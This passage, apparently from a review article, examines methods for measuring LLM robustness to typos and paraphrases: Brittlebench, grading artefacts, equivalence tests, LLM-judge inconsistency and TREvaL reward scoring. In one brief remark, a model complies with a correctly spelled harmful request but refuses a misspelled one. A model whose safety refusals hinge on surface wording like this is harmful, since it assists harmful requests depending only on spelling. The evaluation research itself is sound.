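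In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) applied the same kind of split to repeated runs of unchanged questions. When two models answer the same questions, the noise from rerunning them is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, the rerun noise was typically more than twice as large. Averaging several runs of each prompt reduces it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets out a fuller model with the separate terms a brittleness score would need for questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs.

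This problem affects Brittlebench's accuracy figures less. Random switches from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancel out in an average over thousands of questions, but both add to the variance. The drops in accuracy are therefore better evidence about typos than the brittleness scores.

### How much accuracy the models lost

Averaged over the six benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3 points. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to minimal, partly because many evaluations use that setting to save computing. They say it probably understates what the model can do.

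Claude's worst result came from runs of extra spaces, while GPT-5's came from typos. Typos alone lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points, and by only about 2% on MMLU. Other changes to the text, apart from padding, also lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points. When another model paraphrased the questions, GPT-5 lost 4.6 to 5.7 points and Claude lost at most 0.4. So part of GPT-5's 9.3-point loss may have little to do with spelling. For example, GPT-5 might have memorized some questions in their original wording, in which case any rewording would lower its score.

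The averages are also uncertain because they cover only six benchmarks, which differ a lot. The 95% confidence interval for the worst word-level loss runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. The intervals overlap so much that they don't show which model is more robust.

The worst word-level losses among the open-weight models were between 7.1 and 9.4 points, so the larger and newer commercial models weren't clearly better. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Typos affected the ranking less than adding quotation marks did.

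Brittlebench also includes HumanEval, in which a model has to write a working Python function. Word-level changes to the prompts cut Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model often copied the corruption into its code. In one example, a split word in the prompt led to the line `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which is a real failure because the code can't run. But the automatic tests would also reject working code if the model had copied a misspelled function name, which a user could easily fix.

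### Whether reasoning helps

A model that reasons before answering may notice a typo and work out the intended word. Romanou and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to think step by step on prompts with typos, deleted words or extra spaces. Without reasoning, these changes lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%. With it, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6%. Reasoning therefore reduced the loss from 2.79 points to 2.38, a small but statistically significant difference over the 83,870 questions.

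An LLM judge also rated the written reasoning about two points lower on a 100-point scale when the prompt was corrupted. Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps mainly when the corruption hasn't damaged it.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found the opposite with a newer model, GPT-5.4. They gave 10% of the words one typo each, a much more realistic rate than Brittlebench's, and tested the model on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. The table shows its average accuracy with built-in reasoning off and with it set to high.

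| GPT-5.4 | Clean | Wrong neighboring key | Two letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| High reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

Wrong keys lowered scores by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues propose that long reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it. That could be right, but 400 questions are few for comparing two losses, and the pattern varies by benchmark and type of typo. With high reasoning, wrong keys and swapped letters lowered the HellaSwag score by 23 and 8 points respectively, and the GSM8K score by 9 and 23. Brittlebench's comparison covers far more questions but only one model, and it asked the model to think step by step rather than using a built-in reasoning mode. It isn't yet clear whether reasoning helps, but neither study suggests that it makes typos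 harmless.

Some of GPT-5.4's loss on GSM8K probably also reflects prompts that would fail Brittlebench's rule, because Zhu, Zhang and colleagues didn't protect numbers from corruption. In their tests of four open-weight models, letter or digit swaps changed a right answer on GSM8K to a wrong one 77% of the time when they hit a number, and 33% of the time otherwise. If "48 apples" becomes "84 apples", the question is still clear but has a new answer. A model that calculates with 84 has done what the prompt asked, but the old answer key marks it wrong. Brittlebench's typo program avoids equations and mathematical expressions for this reason.

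GPT-5.4 is the newest OpenAI model in these studies, and the next newest is the Harvard study's GPT-5.2. In October 2026, *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* tested six models, including Gemma-3-27B, on French prompts. Typing errors at the highest rate tested lowered the models' accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points, more than any other change did. Larger models lost less accuracy within each of the two model families it covered.

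### Wrong answers and badly read ones

All these measured losses are accurate only if the replies marked wrong are in fact wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of what researchers had called sensitivity to prompts came from faulty marking.

Hua and colleagues gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates. A template is the text around a question, such as the instruction and the format of the answer options. One might label the options A to D and another might number them. They first scored four of the models on multiple-choice questions by a common method, which takes the listed option the model gives the highest probability as its choice, without using its reply. This can go wrong if the template leads the model to phrase its answer differently.

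Under this method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open-weight model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% on the harder part of ARC, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Hua and colleagues then had the model write out its answers and gave them to an LLM judge together with the correct ones. The standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. The ranking of the four models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

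For competition maths problems, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, gave results about as stable as the judge's, so the remedy doesn't have to be a language model. The instability came from marking that accepted an answer in only one form.

However, a stable average can hide unstable answers. Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and on GPQA only 52% did. If a new template makes two correct answers wrong and two wrong answers correct, the model's accuracy doesn't change, but the users who asked the first two questions now get wrong answers. Under the variance split, all four questions would count as signs of brittleness. As with Brittlebench, some of the changes Hua and colleagues found might also appear if the same template were run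 twice.

The study varied the templates but not the spelling of the questions, so it doesn't settle whether typos cause real errors. A new template mostly affects the form of the answer, which rigid marking handles badly, whereas a typo affects the question the model reads. If a missing letter leads a model to answer "Vienna" when the correct answer is "Canberra", a careful judge will mark it wrong just as a rigid program would.

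Brittlebench has each model write a reply with its chosen letter inside a tag, and a program reads the letter from there. This also avoids the method that failed so badly on Gemma-2. But a model that chooses the right option and omits the tag still gets no credit, and a corrupted prompt might make this more common.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 give some reason to suspect this. Its clean accuracy was 78.6% in the main results but 92.0% in the comparison of reasoning, which left out questions where the program couldn't read an answer. The same three changes also lowered its accuracy less in that comparison, by an average of 2.8 points instead of about 5. Unreadable answers may account for part of the difference. But the comparison also counts every question equally, which gives large benchmarks like MMLU more weight, and Claude lost little on MMLU. The published scores aren't enough to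 separate the two explanations.

Grading faults can also hide the effect of typos. *Adding typos made Haiku's accuracy go up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of Anthropic's small Haiku models on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Their scores rose as the prompts gained more typos. The grading software read only the last block of code in each reply, and Haiku often wrote several. With more typos, Haiku switched to writing a single block about 20% of the time, so the software read the whole answer. On two other benchmarks without this fault, typos lowered Haiku's accuracy.

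An LLM judge would avoid some of these faults but can introduce others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges the same ten questions under two sets of instructions that meant the same thing. The wording affected how consistent the judges were, and for several questions it changed the majority verdict. The judge in Hua and colleagues' study had a correct answer to compare with and agreed closely with people, so its verdicts were probably more reliable. A good test of robustness to typos would corrupt the questions as Brittlebench does, run each version several times, and have an LLM judge read the complete replies, with people checking a sample.

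### What an answer key leaves out

Even perfect marking would record only whether the answer was right. Romanou and colleagues note that their scores don't capture changes from one wrong answer to another or changes in the model's confidence. The French study, which measured confidence as well as accuracy, found that Gemma-3-27B lost less accuracy from heavy typing errors than from light ones, but the heavy errors still worsened a score that penalizes a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. Someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the extra typos had done no harm.

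A more practical problem is that a reply can lose its explanation and still get full marks, as happened when a model solved the equation without showing its working.

Scoring answers against a key also misses changes in tone. A model might respond to bad spelling by simplifying its language or by opening with a remark about the user's English. Many users would notice, and some would be offended.

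Multiple-choice benchmarks also leave out requests that have no reference answer, such as the one for a bakery name, so a high score doesn't show how typos affect replies to those requests. To test them, researchers need something else to compare the reply with, and the obvious candidate is the model's own reply to the clean prompt.

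## Equivalence tests: the reply must mean the same as the clean reply

When the model's own clean reply is the standard, nobody has to write an answer key. A company can run the test on its customers' questions, and software can make the corrupted prompts and compare the replies. IBM and LatticeFlow, which sells software for evaluating AI systems, offer such tests.

### Two tools, step by step

LatticeFlow's *Text Robustness* makes two groups of variants of each question in a set. A program makes the first group by adding typos, odd capitals, punctuation errors and stray spaces. A language model makes the second by rephrasing the question or replacing words with synonyms. The model under test then answers the clean question and each variant once.

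The language model that wrote the paraphrases also judges the replies. It compares the clean reply with the reply to each variant, and treats the two as equivalent if they give the same core facts, numbers, units and yes-or-no decisions. They can differ in wording, formatting and tone, but they can't contradict each other, and neither can add or omit anything that would materially change the answer. The judge gives 1 for an equivalent reply, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a different one. The final score is the share of replies equivalent to the clean one. LatticeFlow calls 0.7 "moderately robust" and 0.9 "highly robust".

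This leaves unclear how much a partial match adds to the score. If six replies out of ten match fully, two match partly and two don't match, the score is 0.6 when only full matches count and 0.7 when each partial match counts as half.

In one of LatticeFlow's examples, a model correctly answers a clean question about the boiling point of water. When the question becomes "Wat is the boyling poit of watter in celcious?", the model asks the user to rephrase it and scores 0. That seems fair, since the question is still easy to read. But a model that asks which country the user meant by "Austraia" would also score 0 under this rule, though asking may be the best response.

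IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* (2025) works in much the same way on a smaller scale. It samples prompts from a test set, five by default, and makes variants by changing punctuation or capitals, adding typos, or paraphrasing. It compares the reply to each variant with the original reply and counts how many are meaningfully different. IBM doesn't define "meaningfully different".

The formula divides the number of variants that changed the reply by the total number of variants, so two changed replies out of ten give 0.2. But IBM says a score near 1 means the model is robust and a score near 0 means it is sensitive, which would give the worst possible score to a model whose replies never changed. The intended score is presumably one minus the formula, or 0.8 in this case. The test also uses only five prompts with two variants each, so a single changed reply moves the score by 0.1.

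### Deciding whether two replies mean the same

Comparing the words of two replies doesn't work well, because the same meaning can be worded in many ways. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which a patient would take as the same advice. Testers use three main methods to detect when two replies mean the same thing.

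Embedding similarity is the equivalence test that takes the least computation. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Testers usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, which multiplies them number by number, adds up the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and the tester chooses a cut-off above which two replies count as equivalent.

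A single similarity score for the whole reply can miss a small but important change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that a reply can stay similar overall while a name, a number or the conclusion changes. Their training method splits both replies into segments, matches them up and penalizes those whose meaning has changed the most. A tester could compare replies in the same way.

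The second method checks entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Canberra is an inland city and the capital of Australia" entails "Canberra is the capital of Australia", but not the reverse, because the shorter sentence doesn't say that the city is inland. Two replies have the same meaning only if each entails the other, so a model trained to recognize entailment has to check both directions.

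Semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, uses this two-way check to sort many replies to one prompt into groups with the same meaning. It then calculates how evenly the replies are spread over the groups:

H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of replies in group g. The entropy is 0.72 bits if eight replies out of ten say Canberra and two say Sydney, but also if eight say Sydney and two say Canberra. A test of typos therefore can't just compare the entropy before and after the typos are added. It can, however, use the grouping to check whether the replies to the corrupted prompt fall into the same groups as the clean ones.

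The third method is an LLM judge with written instructions, like the one in LatticeFlow's test. It can ignore differences that don't matter to the user, but how well it does so depends on its instructions and abilities.

The methods disagree on a pair of replies from LatticeFlow's documentation. The clean reply is "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at standard atmospheric pressure." The reply to a paraphrased question is "Water transitions from liquid to gas at 212 degrees Celsius." An embedding model would probably rate these as close, since both give a Celsius temperature at which water turns to gas. But neither entails the other, and a judge should see that the second reply labels the Fahrenheit number as Celsius.

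If we correct 212 to 100, the judge should accept the pair. A strict entailment check might still reject it, because the second reply doesn't mention pressure. Most users would agree with the judge in both cases.

### How often a model agrees with itself

Both tools compare each reply with a single clean reply, and neither runs the clean prompt again to get a resampling baseline.

Suppose a tester asks a model the same clean questions twice, and the two replies agree in meaning 80% of the time. The tester then adds a typo to the second copy of each question, and agreement falls by only two points, to 78%. Without the resampling baseline of 80%, the tester might conclude that typos had changed 22% of the replies.

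A second model's replies might agree 99% of the time on clean questions and 90% of the time after a typo. On LatticeFlow's scale, this model is highly robust and the first is moderately robust. But typos lower the second model's agreement rate by nine points, more than four times the first model's drop.

Measuring small losses also takes a lot of data. With 100 questions in each comparison, the margin of error on the difference between 80% and 78% is about 11 points. Reducing it to two points takes around 3,200 questions. Few equivalence tests include a baseline. One that does is a study of patient messages, covered in a later section.

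Subtracting the baseline can also mislead, because a typo may make a model more consistent. Suppose a model answers a clean question with "Canberra" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20% of the time. Two clean replies are both "Canberra" 64% of the time and both "Sydney" 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. If a typo makes the model always answer "Canberra", a clean reply and a reply to the corrupted prompt agree 80% of the time. The typo appears to increase agreement by 12 points, even though it changed how often the model gives each answer.

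The solution is to rerun the corrupted prompt as well and average the two baselines. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, do this in a study of LLM judges, and they derive what the difference then measures:

agreement between the two prompts − average agreement within each prompt = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

In this formula, pₖ is the probability of reply k to the first prompt and qₖ is its probability for the second. In the Canberra example, the average baseline is (68% + 100%) ÷ 2, or 84%, and agreement between the prompts is 80%. The difference is −4 points, which matches −½ (0.2² + 0.2²). The difference can be zero only if each reply is equally likely under both prompts.

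Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a small loss of agreement may mean that noise has hidden the effect, because a model that often disagrees with itself has less agreement to lose. They don't interpret results where repeated runs agree less than 90% of the time. By that rule, the model in the example, which agrees with itself 80% of the time, is too inconsistent for a tester to conclude much from a drop to 78%.

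Requests for ideas are the extreme case. If two replies to the clean prompt "Suggest a name for my bakery" give the same name only 3% of the time, a typo can't lower agreement by more than three percentage points, however much it changes the replies.

### Comparing whole sets of replies

A tester can collect many replies to each prompt and compare the two sets, instead of sorting pairs of replies into "same" and "different". Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar proposed such a test in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) and refined it in a 2025 paper.

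The test starts with an equal number of replies to the clean prompt and the changed one, for example 20 of each. An embedding model then scores the similarity of every pair of clean replies, which gives 190 scores, and of every pair with one reply from each prompt, which gives 400. The first set shows how much replies vary when the prompt stays the same. If the change to the prompt made no difference, the second set should have a similar distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between the two distributions as a single number, which is zero when they are identical.

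To find out whether chance could have produced the gap, Rauba and colleagues use a permutation test. They mix all 40 replies together, split them at random into two groups of 20, and calculate the gap again. If the change to the prompt did nothing, the true grouping is no more special than a random one. After many random splits, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of splits with a gap at least as large as the real one) ÷ (1 + number of splits)

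If nine out of 999 random splits produce a gap that large, p is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01. That would be fairly strong evidence that the change affected the replies.

Rauba and colleagues tried the method by adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected only non-medical roles to change the replies. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a statistically significant effect, while "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (a reviewer for an AI conference) did. "Child" and "robot from the future" didn't, so the results only partly matched their expectations. These experiments don't show how typos affect replies, and the models are now old, but the same method would work for typos.

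It also handles the boiling-point example better than a fixed cut-off. If a model words its answer almost identically each time, a consistent switch from 100 to 212 should be detectable even when the embeddings are close, because clean replies differ from each other even less. The switch may go undetected if the wording varies a lot. Rauba and colleagues note that a negative result only means that their similarity measure detected no shift. They also found that the results depended on the embedding model.

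With enough replies, the test can give a positive result for a change in style that no user would mind. The p-value measures the evidence that something changed, and the size of the gap is a better guide to how much, but neither shows whether the replies got worse.

### A limit on the prompt and a limit on the reply

More formal definitions treat robustness as a relation between two distances. A model is robust to small changes in a prompt x if, for every changed prompt x′:

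if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then D(M(x), M(x′)) < δ

Here d is a distance between prompts and D is a distance between replies. The budget ε is the largest change to the prompt that counts as small, and δ is the change in the reply at which the model fails.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives several ways to measure the budget, which is how much two prompts may differ. One counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one prompt into the other, and typically allows one to ten edits for typos and short insertions. Another uses the cosine similarity of the prompts' embeddings, with a budget of 0.05 to 0.2 for paraphrases.

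Counting edits has the same weakness as counting wrong letters. Swapping the currencies in "How many euros are 10 pounds?" takes about two token edits, well within the budget, so a model that rightly changed its answer would break the rule. The definition must therefore also require that the edits preserve the prompt's meaning.

Maloyan measures the change in the reply by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, one step at a time. This detects changes before they alter the text, but it can also be affected by wording alone. If a typo makes the model begin with "Canberra is" instead of "The capital is", the probabilities differ a lot while the meaning stays the same.

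A test can also leave the budget open and measure how much change a model can take. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) does this for prompts that describe programming tasks. It sorts variants of a prompt by distance from the original, gives them to the model in that order, and stops at the first failure. A reply can count as a failure if it differs from the original reply by δ or more. If the model passes at distances 1 and 2 but fails at distance 4, its largest safe distance is 2 and its smallest distance to failure is 4. The paper reports both numbers, averaged over many prompts, because with text there may be no variant in between.

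This search runs each variant once, so it can mistake random variation in the replies for an effect of the prompt change. If random variation alone gave each harmless variant a one-in-five chance of getting a different reply, the search would stop after five variants on average, and the result would be weak evidence of how the changes affect the reply.

### Weighing damage to the output against change in the input

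An older criterion avoids fixed limits by comparing the change in the input's meaning with the change in the output's. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) studied attacks on translation software in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They argued that an attack reveals a fault only if it preserves the meaning of the input and destroys the meaning of the output. If "he's very friendly" becomes "he's very adversarial", the translation should change too.

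Their score for an attack adds the similarity of the two inputs to the damage to the output:

S = s(x, x′) + [s(y, M(x)) − s(y, M(x′))] ÷ s(y, M(x))

The function s measures similarity from 0 to 1, and y is a human reference translation. The second term is the share of the original translation's similarity to the reference that the attack removed, or zero if the translation improved. When S is above 1, the output has lost more similarity than the input.

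One of their examples is the French sentence "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès", which a person had translated as "They plow it right back into filing more troll lawsuits." The attack misspelled three words as "Ilss", "dierctement" and "engagaent". The similarity of the two inputs was 0.81, so the input lost 0.19. The typos reduced the model's translation from clumsy but readable to the fragment ".. de plus.", and it lost 0.84 of its similarity to the reference. Adding the input similarity to the output loss gives 0.81 + 0.84 = 1.65, which makes this a successful attack and a clear fault in the model.

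Their example of an unsuccessful attack is less convincing. "C'était en Juillet 1969" became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The month disappeared, but the formula measured no damage because the broken translation shared the words "This is" with the reference, "This is from July, 1969". The formula also gave the two inputs a similarity of only 0.54, although a French reader would easily recognize both misspelled words.

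Both errors come from the similarity measure, chrF, which counts short runs of characters that two texts share. Michel and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human ratings better than two common alternatives. But its correlation with human ratings of the French inputs was only 0.59, and for inputs with swapped letters it was 0.38. The criterion doesn't depend on chrF, so a tester could use a better measure today.

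The criterion differs from a pure equivalence test in that it measures damage against a human translation. This avoids treating a bad clean output as the ideal, but it requires a reference answer, which a pure equivalence test does not. The criterion also lets the output get worse in proportion to how much the input changed, which is too lenient for a chat prompt that looks messy but is still clear.

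### Judges that change their minds

An LLM judge used to decide equivalence may not be robust itself. Several studies from 2026 suggest that its verdict depends partly on how the tester words the instructions.

Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judge models the same items under two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each instruction unchanged to subtract the judge's own inconsistency. The table shows the average drop in agreement caused by the rewording, excluding judges that were too inconsistent to measure.

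| What the judge had to do | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two replies | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

The five-point scale explains much of the first result. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. None of the four tasks tests whether two replies mean the same, but the result suggests that a yes-or-no question will give steadier verdicts than a scale with a partial score in the middle. The choice of judge also matters. On the five-point scale, the loss from rewording was 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 33 for the much older LLaMA-3-8B.

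A second study, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), includes a task much closer to an equivalence test, in which models rated from 1 to 5 how far the content of two texts overlaps. The study gave five judge models five versions of each instruction and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two sets of ratings. Repeated runs with the same wording reached 0.89. When the wording changed, agreement fell to 0.24 according to the paper's summary, although its detailed results average 0.40. On the overlap task, agreement averaged 0.39. People given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

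Most of the disagreements that Bellibatlu and colleagues found on their five-point scale were between neighboring ratings. Fleiss' kappa treats a change from 4 to 5 as a complete disagreement, so these figures probably make the judges look worse than they are. But a one-point change could still affect whether a pair of replies counts as equivalent.

Judges can also give different verdicts when the instructions stay the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two judges repeatedly compared the same pairs of replies, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the result of 50 runs 95% of the time. The replies in each pair were deliberately close in quality, which makes the choice harder than most decisions about equivalence.

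This matters for Hua and colleagues' claim that using a judge removes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts, since some of that sensitivity may move to the judge. A tester can limit the problem by wording the judge's instructions in several ways and taking the most common verdict. Subasic and colleagues found that verdicts reached under more than half of the wordings agreed better with people, though part of the gain may come from excluding cases without a majority.

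The resampling baseline helps here too, if the same judge compares the pairs of clean replies and the pairs in which one prompt had a typo. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of equivalent pairs in each comparison, both agreement rates fall by about the same amount, and the difference between them hardly changes. Errors that are more common after a typo won't cancel.

### When the clean reply is wrong

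The main objection to equivalence tests is that the clean reply may be a poor standard. If that reply is wrong, as in the earlier example of Sydney and Canberra, a model passes by repeating the mistake when the prompt has a typo and fails if it gives the right answer instead.

A large share of the failures in an equivalence test can be improvements. Suppose a model gets 700 out of 1,000 clean questions right. Typos make 40 of its right answers wrong and 40 of its wrong answers right, so its accuracy stays at 70%. An equivalence test counts at least 80 failures, including the 40 corrected answers.

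The same thing can happen with safety. A model may comply with a correctly spelled harmful request but refuse the same request when it contains a typo. The refusal is the better reply, but it doesn't mean the same as the clean one. *Can Typos Cause Harm?* (Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Arizona State University, 2026) found that harmless changes such as typos moved replies towards safety as well as away from it.

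Defenders of these tests can answer that a tester can measure correctness separately from stability. Bellibatlu and colleagues take this view of their own measure, which gives full marks to a judge whose verdict on every item is wrong but stays the same under both wordings. This is reasonable for a measure of stability, but it doesn't help a user who gets the same wrong answer however they spell the question.

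Disagreement is still useful as a warning. When a question has only one right answer and two replies contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a tester can discover this without knowing the answer. People can then check those questions first. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the replies are right, because both may contain the same mistake. Testers could solve this problem by removing questions with a wrong clean reply, but they would need the answer key that the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

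When a request is open-ended, the reply to a corrupted prompt can differ from the clean reply because it is better. A model might offer one dull bakery name when the request is clean, and five good ones with reasons when it contains a typo. An equivalence test would fail the second reply, though most bakers would prefer it. A tester has to compare the quality of the two replies to credit the improvement.

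## TREvaL: the reply must be as good as the clean reply

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, used a reward model to score the quality of replies. They called the method "Reward Model for Reasonable Robustness Evaluation", or TREvaL. A chat model does well if its replies to corrupted prompts score about as high as its replies to clean prompts, even if the content differs.

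### How a reward model scores a reply

Developers build reward models because people can't grade every reply that a chat model writes during training. First, people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then train a language model to turn a prompt and a reply into a single number, with higher numbers for the replies people chose. The usual training rule, which Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) describe in *reWordBench*, treats the gap between two scores as a prediction:

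P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Here r(x, A) is the score of reply A to prompt x. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the model until these predictions fit the human choices as well as possible.

The finished reward model can score any number of replies. Developers mostly use it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chat model to write replies that score highly. Wang and colleagues instead used the scores to test chat models. They used one model that scores helpfulness and another, called a cost model, that scores harm. Both came from Beaver, an open project that also produced one of the chat models they tested.

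### The procedure

Wang and colleagues had two objections to accuracy as a measure of robustness. A one-word answer reveals little about a model used mainly to write whole paragraphs. A typo can also disrupt a model's understanding of a question without making it choose a wrong option, so the accuracy score doesn't change. They therefore wanted questions that need a long reply and have no single correct answer.

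TREvaL took 5,600 prompts from Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into a search engine, and discarded the answer key. Beaver-7B answered the prompts, and TREvaL kept the 1,000 with the longest replies. This filter was rough, since the selection includes a riddle about an Islamic scholar and mathematician who died in 1131, which has one good answer, Omar Khayyam.

Wang and colleagues then made nine corrupted versions of each prompt, using misspellings, swapped words or synonyms at three levels, which they describe as changing 10%, 20% and 33% of the sentence. The percentages seem to refer to words for swaps and synonyms, and to characters for misspellings. In an eight-word question that they print in all nine versions, the 10% swap and the 10% synonym are identical to the clean prompt, presumably because 10% of eight words is less than one. The 33% misspelling of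 the same question is "wuhitatf isop the cmemaningc komf veruonicla ipn english?", which adds 14 letters to 43 characters. A patient reader might work it out, but it has far more errors than people make by accident.

The chat model replied to the clean prompt and to each corrupted version. The reward model scored each reply together with the prompt that had produced it, and Wang and colleagues calculated the drop as a percentage:

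drop = (average clean score − average corrupted score) ÷ average clean score

The table gives the average over all nine versions for five of the seven models. The last column restates the drop in points.

| Model | Training | Clean helpfulness score | Average drop | In points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Text prediction only | 22.6 | 7.8% | 1.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | Llama plus examples of good replies | 37.2 | 7.8% | 2.9 |
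| Beaver-7B | Alpaca plus RLHF | 43.2 | 11.0% | 4.7 |
| Llama2-7B | Text prediction only | 50.2 | 4.9% | 2.4 |
| Llama2-chat-7B | Llama2 plus examples and RLHF | 60.8 | 5.4% | 3.3 |

Size made no clear difference. The 13B and 70B versions of Llama2-chat dropped by 6.3% and 5.0%.

Misspellings lowered scores the most. At the highest level they lowered Llama2-chat-70B's score by 21.5%, while swaps and synonyms lowered it by less than 3%. These are 2023 models, and newer ones are probably more robust. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (2026) reports that many current models still perform well when the letters in nearly every word are shuffled.

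Wang and colleagues drew a surprising conclusion from the table: fine-tuning, whether on example replies or with RLHF, makes models less robust. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) kept this claim in the abstract of a journal version with the same title and called for more attention to robustness during fine-tuning. All the figures here come from the 2023 preprint.

### Percentages and points

The claim depends partly on whether we measure the loss in percentages or points. With misspellings at the highest level, Llama's score fell from 22.6 to 15.7 and Alpaca's from 37.2 to 27.7. Alpaca was more robust in percentages, losing 25.5% to Llama's 30.5%, but less robust in points, losing 9.5 to Llama's 6.9. Alpaca's replies to these badly misspelled prompts also scored higher than Llama's replies to clean ones.

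Percentages make sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as money or the number of correct answers. Reward scores have no natural zero. The training rule uses only the gap between two scores, and adding the same constant c to every score leaves the gap unchanged:

(r(x, A) + c) − (r(x, B) + c) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The two sets of scores therefore predict the same human preferences, but they give different percentages. If we add 50 to every score, Llama falls from 72.6 to 65.7, a drop of 9.5%, and Alpaca falls from 87.2 to 77.7, a drop of 10.9%. Now Alpaca looks less robust in percentages too. Adding any constant above about 16 reverses the order. If we subtract 20 instead, Llama falls from 2.6 to −4.3, a drop of 265%.

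Reward models learn from rankings, so a score of 40 means little in isolation. Wang and colleagues therefore argued that only the drop rate measures robustness, not the score itself. But a percentage drop depends on where zero is, and rankings don't determine that. They rescaled the scores before reporting them, which only moved the zero to another arbitrary place.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a loss in points, but the loss still depends on the reward model's units, so it can't be compared with a loss from a different model. The prediction formula avoids this problem by turning a gap between raw scores into a probability. A tester could report how often people would be expected to prefer the clean reply, and 60% would mean the same thing for any well-calibrated reward model.

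The fine-tuning claim looks stronger when the loss is measured in points. The average loss rises from 1.8 for Llama to 2.9 for Alpaca and 4.7 for Beaver, but Llama may have had few points to lose. Its average reply to a clean prompt scored 22.6. Beaver answered a misspelled question about computer crime with a remark about the number of hoops in croquet, and that reply scored 26.7. Scores for different questions are hard to compare, but if a reply about croquet scores higher than Llama's average, a typo can't make Llama's replies much worse.

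The choice of reward model also puts Beaver at a disadvantage. Beaver's developers probably trained it to score highly on this reward model or a closely related one. Some of its clean score may therefore come from habits that this reward model rewards, and Beaver could lose those points on an unusual prompt without becoming less useful. Scores from an unrelated reward model would help to show whether this happened.

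Wang and colleagues' second argument comes from disturbing the models' parameters instead of their prompts. They report that this changed the reward more in the fine-tuned models. That may be relevant to how stable the training is, but a typo doesn't alter a model's parameters.

The fine-tuned models lost more points, and Beaver lost more by either measure. Even so, a user who can't spell would do best with Beaver, by a small margin over Alpaca. With misspellings at the highest level, Beaver scored 28.4, Alpaca 27.7 and Llama 15.7.

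### One question about the name Veronica

Wang and colleagues print some of Beaver's replies with the scores that go into the averages. In one set, the clean prompt asks for the meaning of "veronica" in English.

| Corruption | Prompt | Beaver's reply | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | what is the meaning of veronica in english? | A female name of Latin origin that means "true image" | 42.3 | |
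| Synonym, 20% | what is the meaning that veronica in english? | The same meaning and origin, in about half as many words | 31.9 | 24.6% |
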